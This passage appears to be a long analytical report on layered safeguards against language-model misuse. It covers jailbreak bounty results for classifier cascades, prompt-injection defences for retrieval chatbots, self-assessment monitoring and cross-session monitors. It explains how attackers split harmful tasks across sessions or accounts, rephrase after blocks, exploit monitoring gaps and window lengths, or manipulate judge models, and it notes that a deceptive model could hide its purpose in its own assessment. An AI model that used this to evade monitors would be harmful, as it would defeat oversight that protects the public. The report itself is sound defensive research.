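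The third system uses about 0.43 units of computation per exchange. The fourth uses about 0.055, because its first stage needs almost none and its second runs on only 5.5% of traffic. That is a reduction by a factor of 7.9, close to the eightfold reduction reported in the paper. Anthropic puts the fourth system's total at roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4.

### Results for all four systems

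Anthropic paid outside testers to look for "universal" jailbreaks, methods that work on many harmful questions. Each tester had eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Production queries refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
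|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Testers found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the last two systems. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So it is encouraging that paid testers found none for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but this doesn't show that none exists.

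The ranking by vulnerabilities is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, chance alone would make the newest look at least this much better about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, and the four systems protected three different Claude models. The evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection.

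Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original system for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Measured against the rebuilt version, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than either intermediate system.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the system block anything. The true false-positive rate is probably a little lower, since some of the queries the system would have refused must have been harmful.

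### Three layers for a retrieval chatbot

Anthropic's comparison can't show what each layer adds, because the systems it compares differ in several ways at once. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three layers. The chatbot it tested answers customers' questions using documents retrieved from a collection, so it faces both direct and indirect injection.

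The first layer screens the user's message with known phrases and a small classifier. The second labels each piece of text by source, scans retrieved documents, and tells the model that only the operator may set rules. The third checks the answer for signs that an attack has worked, such as text copied from the operator's private instructions.

The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures. Used alone, input screening lets through 62% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, source labels 73%, and the output check 54%. If the layers failed independently, multiplying these shares would give the share that gets through all three.

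| Active layers | Attack success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Input screening | 44.2% | |
| Source labels | 51.8% | |
| Output check | 38.6% | |
| Input screening and source labels | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Input screening and output check | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Source labels and output check | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

Adding a third layer to the best pair roughly halved the remaining attacks, so none of the layers was redundant. The three layers together reduced attacks by 60.1 percentage points, less than the 79.6 points their separate reductions add up to, so Ahmed and colleagues are wrong to claim that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones. It could not have been greater, because only 71.4 points were available. The three layers did do better than independent ones would have, which is a more sensible comparison.

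These numbers are less certain than the paper suggests. Most of the 5,080 samples it describes as its evaluation were training data, and the test used only 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries. Many of the attacks were paraphrases of each other, and the paper doesn't report keeping related ones from being split between the training and test sets.

The false-positive rates are also puzzling. The full system flagged 4.8% of harmless queries, while input screening alone flagged 5.1%, yet adding layers can't unblock a query that the first layer has already blocked. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that source labels stop injections before they reach the output check, but this doesn't explain the lower rate because harmless queries contain no injections.

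The system also has no memory of earlier turns. Thirty-two attacks got through all three layers, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute five of them to instructions spread over several turns. They propose keeping a running score for the session, as some detectors described earlier do.

### Input and output checks on open-weight models

Many operators of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't afford to train classifiers for them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines two layers that need no training. The first marks the user's message as data and reminds the model of its safety rules. In the second, the same model checks its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and withholds the answer if it looks harmful.

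This defence was tested on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt for each and then with an automated attacker that had ten attempts.

| Model and defence | Fixed prompts | Ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

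The defence helped on both models, but the fixed prompts made it look much stronger than it was. Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts, not from learning. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the defended model's replies and on 41 when it couldn't. So making refusals less informative would probably not help much against this attacker.

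The output check added the most protection. On Qwen with fixed prompts, 20.3% of attacks succeeded when the message was marked as data. Adding the reminder reduced this only to 18.3%, and adding the output check reduced it to 9.7%. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 mistaken refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. Those refusals came from a test designed to provoke them, so ordinary users would see fewer.

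Bayoumi and colleagues report that input defences tend to fail on the same requests. Of the requests that defeated the data markers under repeated attack, 73% also defeated the reminder. If the failures were independent, that figure would have been about 60%, because the reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests. The correlation is about 0.3, and as in the earlier arithmetic, even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of a second layer.

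A poor first stage can let attacks through a cascade. In an earlier version of Bayoumi and colleagues' design, a classifier scored each prompt, and only those it rated risky got the extra protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed it and applied both layers to every request, which led to more mistaken refusals.

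### OpenAI's topic filter and stronger monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first detects a subject instead of an attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers scan messages for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If one flags a message, a reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is too dangerous. The reasoning model is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for classifying content according to a written policy.

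OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company sometimes runs its reasoning model in parallel with the conversation. This gives the user a faster reply, but some harmful text may appear before the reasoning model intervenes.

A topic filter can have high recall because the subject is often easier to recognise than the intent. It also makes harmful cases less rare at the second stage. If 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations are about biology, including all 10 harmful ones, a second check with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 if it ran on every conversation. In practice the rate would be higher, because harmless biology conversations resemble harmful ones much more than conversations about recipes do. At 10%, there would be about 200 false alarms. An attacker who hides the subject can still get past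 the first stage.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. If they detect a possibly harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check blocks the answer or lets it continue. For most users, a false alarm therefore causes only a short wait. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

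The protected model's own refusals are another layer. OpenAI trains them separately from its biology classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". This should reduce shared errors, though it can't remove them if the model and the classifiers learn from similar examples.

### What guards recent frontier models

The outside evaluator SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards as a whole with BioTIER, the set of biological requests mentioned earlier. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* attributes the best results on this test, where over 90% of high-risk requests were refused, to combining the model's own refusals with safeguards outside the model.

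OpenAI also varies the layers by user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts it considers higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of security requests, and the monitors read more context. OpenAI also looks for misuse after conversations have taken place.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that send a flagged biology request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer. Partly for this reason, Anthropic could launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrow the filter later. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update cut switches to Opus 5 by about 85%, although professional work in areas such as virology still triggers them.

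The same model can also have different layers for different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

These companies also rely on measures that don't judge conversations. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring as one of five current practices, alongside filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting access, and testing before release.

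### Traffic that no layer checks

A classifier can only catch an attack that passes through it. If a share $c$ of harmful conversations passes through a classifier with recall $r$, the overall recall is $c \times r$. For example, a classifier with 95% recall that covers 90% of harmful conversations catches 85.5% of all harmful conversations. An attacker who knows of a route that avoids the classifier will use it, so the classifier may cover a much smaller share of harmful conversations than of ordinary ones.

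Anthropic found such a gap in its own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the vendors that vetted them had weak screening.

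A setting meant only for internal use caused the failure. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. The two layers seemed separate, but they failed together because they depended on the same setting.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors and staff had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though The Next Web mentions a handful of conversations on topics with both harmful and legitimate uses. The check covered only the human side of the conversations, and a patient attacker's messages can look harmless.

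The gap was open during the month when Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate. That rate and the results from paid testers measure how the classifiers perform where they run, so they would have been the same without the gap. Anthropic now considers it more likely that other such gaps exist.

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra doesn't cover one of its older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor checks them one by one but can't link them into a full history or pause the conversation automatically.

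Cunningham and colleagues had already found in their own tests that infrastructure bugs can be as effective as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system. An operator can do this by regularly sending a known harmful request through every route to the model, including internal ones, and checking that the system blocks and logs it. On the contractor platforms, one such request would probably have revealed the problem in the first week.

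## What can be done when misuse is spread over many sessions or accounts?

Even a classifier that runs on every route to the model can miss a task divided among several sessions. In September, Anthropic documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

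Improving a detector that reads only one session doesn't solve this problem, because some of the evidence is in other sessions. If the bank's clerk asks about the identity checks on Monday, then makes the claim and the request in a new session on Tuesday, Tuesday's session contains no sign that the clerk only just learned what the checks are.

### What an operator needs to link sessions

To connect the two sessions, the bank has to keep Monday's record until Tuesday and know that the same person typed both. A staff login is enough to identify the person. Identification is harder for public services, because anybody can open a second account.

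The operator also needs a way to combine what it has stored. The cheapest is to run an ordinary detector on each session, store the flags, and count them for each account. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless sessions and only 15% of the sessions in some divided attack. It would be nearly useless on a single session, but over 20 sessions the flags add up:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Attackers caught | Honest accounts flagged |
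|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 18% |
| 2 | 82% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.1% |

The table assumes that flags are independent, but false flags tend to cluster on the same people, so the last column is probably too optimistic. A fixed threshold for the number of flags also doesn't work for customers of different sizes. A company with 50,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 500 false flags a day, so the operator has to compare each customer's count with the number expected by chance for that many sessions.

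Counting flags cannot distinguish attackers from honest users if each piece of the task looks as innocent as ordinary traffic, because the detector then flags both groups equally often. The operator has to compare the contents of the sessions, which requires keeping more than a list of flags. *Magnet*, for example, tracks the capability a user has accumulated across sessions.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

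In October 2026, Anthropic published a new way to produce such flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software appends a short instruction right after each of Claude's answers, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then returns a compact preliminary assessment. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

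If the bank's assistant ran on Claude, the assessment of Tuesday's session might look like this:

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Does the conversation involve a potentially harmful request? | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Fraud |
| Priority for human review | Low |
| Did Claude refuse? | No |
| One-sentence explanation | The user asked for account details after claiming a check that the conversation doesn't contain |

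The method takes little compute because Claude has just processed the whole conversation, and the intermediate results are still stored in the KV cache. Claude only has to process the instruction and the few tokens of its assessment, whereas a separate guard model would have to process the whole conversation first.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the most detailed figures on computation and training. It reports that the extra computation is less than 2% on real traffic, far less than the first Constitutional Classifiers needed, and that an assessment is about ten tokens long. That is too short to include a sentence of explanation, so perhaps Claude writes the explanation only when it flags something.

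According to the article, Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments of many conversations, which Claude learned to reproduce. Anthropic calculated the training penalty only on the assessments, not the users' messages or Claude's answers, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful material.

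The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated conversations. Claude earned a score on each of six points:

- whether the assessment had a valid format
- whether it flagged the conversation correctly
- whether it chose the right category of harm
- whether it chose the right subcategory
- whether it correctly reported a refusal
- how close its priority score was to the stronger model's

Anthropic also tested whether Claude had merely memorised the categories by removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and on fraud it stayed at 80% or more. Claude presumably has a general understanding of fraud from the rest of its training. A probe trained on fixed labels would be less likely to detect a category missing from its training data.

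Self-assessment improves as the model improves. 凤凰网 reports that, in a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest. This is an advantage over a small separate classifier, which stays the same when the developer releases a better model. However, the method would be of little use to somebody running a small model.

### What the 78% measures

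On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. Zhang and colleagues use the stronger classifier, a language model with detailed instructions, as the reference, so both figures measure agreement with another model. The true recall could be higher or lower.

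Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful conversations. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 780 (78%) of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged.

At worst, the 780 include all 200 harmless conversations, and self-assessment misses every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed. It then catches 580 harmful conversations, a recall of 58%. At best, all 780 are harmful, and self-assessment also catches the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, which gives a recall of 98%. The test would then have wrongly counted those 200 as false positives.

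Claude is also more likely to agree with the reference classifier if that classifier resembles the teacher, the stronger model whose assessments Claude learned from. If the teacher and the classifier share a blind spot, both will miss the same harmful conversations, and the test will count this as success. 凤凰网 lists the teacher's blind spots as one of the method's main limits. People would have to review a sample of conversations that neither model flagged to find out how much both miss.

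The largest model's 96% is well above Fable 5's 78% at the same false-positive rate, so the two tests probably used different conversations or labels.

### From flags to investigations

Harmful conversations are so rare that a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Anthropic therefore uses software to group the day's flags by organisation every night, rather than treating each flag as a case. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

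Zhang and colleagues report that this grouping has already found misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 writes that in one investigation, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the flags led to the discovery of a group that was using Claude Code to automate large-scale investment scams. Self-assessment has also flagged prompt injections and agents that took actions their users hadn't authorised.

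These cases show that counting flags can work when an attacker produces a lot of flagged activity. They are weaker evidence that it would catch an attacker who needs only six sessions and raises few flags. Grouping by organisation can also combine unrelated people. One customer may be an app with thousands of its own users, so after finding the customer, investigators still have to find out who was responsible.

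Legitimate security testers would trigger many flags too. An administrator can authorise research on a particular system by adding a note to the assessment instruction. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but still flags attacks on others. The note has to come from the administrator's software, not from the user.

### Silent review or an immediate block

Anthropic tested using self-assessment to block attacks in real time, but 凤凰网 reports that attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, attackers can tell from a block which message caused the problem, then rephrase it until one version gets through. That may be only part of the reason, since Bayoumi and colleagues' automated attacker gained more from repeated attempts than from learning.

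Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a block, since only one has to go undetected, but they also make a silent monitor more likely to catch the attacker. An investigator may need only a few flags to find the account. If each of ten independent attempts has a 78% chance of being flagged, the chance that the monitor flags none of them is less than one in a million.

However, a silent monitor lets the answer through. With nightly grouping, the safety team may not learn about an attack until the next day, and an agent can do a lot of damage before then. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this point about stolen data, which nobody can get back after it has left. Once the operator bans the account, the attacker also knows that something gave them away.

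The choice between blocking single answers and investigating the group behind them depends on how quickly the harm happens. A scam that runs for weeks gives investigators time, and catching the whole group matters more than refusing one message. If a single answer could help somebody make a weapon, the operator has to block it before delivery. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, and its other classifiers still block answers about weapons.

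### Can a deceived model judge its own conversation?

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate moderation model at least hasn't been through the conversation that persuaded the main model to help. Self-assessment uses the same model, with the attacker's messages still in its context. If a false story convinced Claude that a request was legitimate, Claude may repeat the story in its assessment. An attacker could also write text to manipulate the assessment, as researchers have done with judge models.

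Task Shield is some evidence against this, since it worked well with one model as both agent and judge. But its judge had a narrower task than deciding whether a whole conversation is harmful.

The 78% doesn't settle O'Shei's objection, which concerns the conversations where Claude helped. The flagged conversations probably include many that Claude refused because it had already recognised the problem. Suppose Claude refused 70% of all the conversations and its assessment flagged 95% of those refusals. If the overall figure was 78%, the assessment flagged only about 38% of the conversations where Claude helped. The 70% and 95% are invented, but the assessments record whether Claude refused, so Anthropic can calculate the real figures.

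Self-assessment is even weaker against a deliberately deceptive model, because a model that hides its purpose in an answer could also hide it in the assessment. 凤凰网 names this as another limit. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and fixed controls that no model can bypass through persuasion. For example, the bank's account system refuses to release details without a recorded check.

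### Monitors for divided tasks

If every piece of a harmful task looks innocent, Claude may assess each session correctly and still miss the plan. Researchers have mostly studied this problem within a single long transcript. A 2025 project released DecomposedHarm, a collection in which a user splits a harmful task for an AI agent into ordinary-looking requests. Its researchers proposed a sequential monitor, which reads the requests in order and judges after each one what they add up to. They also found that mixing in random harmless requests made the harmful task harder to recognise.

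Pramod and colleagues built a larger test on this collection. They took 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks, and had a language model write the agent's side and simulate its tools. They added versions with harmless requests between the parts of a task, versions in which the agent refuses, and 2,828 runs based on prompt injections from AgentDojo.

They also asked when each monitor raised its first flag. For every harmful run, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the work with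 no evidence, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections by the usual measure, AUROC. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections, which is close to guessing. But all 17 monitor configurations were poor at placing their first flag inside the window on divided tasks, even though the window was usually wider for these than for injections, with a median of 10 messages compared with 2.

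The researchers allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless runs, which would be far too many for most services. The transcripts are also partly synthetic, and each contains the whole task. An operator would have to join one user's sessions in the right order before using such a monitor across them. A month of someone's conversations would also contain much more harmless material than these transcripts, and even a little harmless material made recognition harder.

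Giving the monitor more history may not help either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious developments. Another approach uses one model to quote the relevant parts of the history and a second to score the quotations.

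An operator can also shorten the history by summarising it. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. They developed it for agents that operate a computer, and called it early research. Summaries make it practical to review many sessions together, but the first step may drop a small detail that matters only in combination with another.

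### When the attacker uses several accounts

Any defence that depends on an account fails if the attacker keeps changing accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests a defence that tracks each user, acknowledges this but argues that tracking accounts is still worthwhile. It suggests making disposable accounts harder to get, for instance by verifying identity or payment details. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers divided intrusions into many plausible requests. Its response included banning the accounts, but its report didn't specify how the attackers had spread the work over them, so the case shows only that bans can be useful.

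A provider can also compare sessions from different accounts directly. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that analyzes each session alongside a group of others, possibly from different users. The researchers compared it with a standard monitor built on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, in simulated traffic with a hundred times as much harmless activity as attack activity.

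| | Monitor with memory across sessions | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1.47% false-positive rate | 65.8% | 55% |
| False-positive rate at 85% recall | 4.30% | 9.01% |

The monitor with memory also caught attacks after fewer harmful steps. Since both monitors used the same model, the gain probably comes from linking sessions. However, the gain is modest. At the lower false-positive rate, the monitor with memory still missed about a third of the attacks, and its advantage was much smaller when there was more harmless traffic. The researchers conclude that the method helps but does not solve distributed misuse.

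Linking accounts by similarity creates false alarms. Thirty students working on the same security assignment would ask similar questions in the same week from different accounts, much as a coordinated group might.

### Why companies objected to stored conversations

Many business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each request and then discards it. The provider can still screen individual requests, but it can't link them across sessions or accounts. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so the company has to keep data long enough to compare those tasks.

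Anthropic chose to keep the data for 30 days. After that, it is deleted automatically unless Anthropic's safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Stolen credentials are probably the best argument for this rule, because the customer is the victim. Somebody who steals a company's access key can send requests that each look like normal work, and the pattern over several days may be the only sign of misuse. Stored messages also let a provider recover when its own detectors fail. The contractor platforms that The Next Web wrote about had no logged flags, so Anthropic had to go back to the original messages.

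Customers in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument, but many still found it difficult to use the models. They had to treat Anthropic as another company holding their data, which meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Many also have legal limits on who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to who would review their data rather than to the review itself.

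### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had worked on with more than 100 customers, and it opened a public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.

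When the software detects a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations. The customer's investigators can read them because they hold the logs.

| | Zero data retention | 30-day rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Nobody | Anthropic | The customer |
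| What automated monitoring can link | Nothing beyond one request | Sessions and accounts within 30 days | Sessions and accounts within a rolling window |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic, with little to examine | Anthropic | The customer |

The customer pays for the storage and has to find people to handle the alerts. A large bank already has such a team, but a smaller company may not, and even correct alerts don't help if nobody reads them.

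A company has good reason to investigate an alert if an employee is misusing the model or a thief has stolen an employee's credentials. But if the company itself is the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. In the child-abuse case, all the flagged activity came from one customer, and Anthropic could act because the flags reached its own staff. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces the risk of sending alerts to an attacker. Separate storage under separate keys probably also makes it harder to link an attack that uses stolen accounts at several companies.

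Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't justified 30 days in particular or disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. The monitoring can only connect sessions that fall within the same window. If an attacker needs six sessions and runs one every two weeks, a 30-day window never contains more than three of them. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the length secret, since an attacker could plan around it, but customers then can't judge how much protection they get in return for storing the data.

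CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, usage measurements and safety signals as well as prompts and answers. Even without any text, a record that an account triggered three fraud alerts in a week reveals something about the account's user. The Stack notes that Anthropic's new policy still requires customers to let the company monitor their use of the model.

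Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. For those months, it gave up the linking it had described as necessary, presumably because it trusted these customers more than the average account.

OpenAI previewed a similar approach, Private Safety Processing, in August, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It looks for risks across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep the data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it under keys they control.

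In OpenAI's design, OpenAI receives a signal, so it could act against a customer that ignores its own alerts. But the signal contains no text, so if an honest customer disputes it, OpenAI can't check it by reading the conversation unless the customer agrees to share it.
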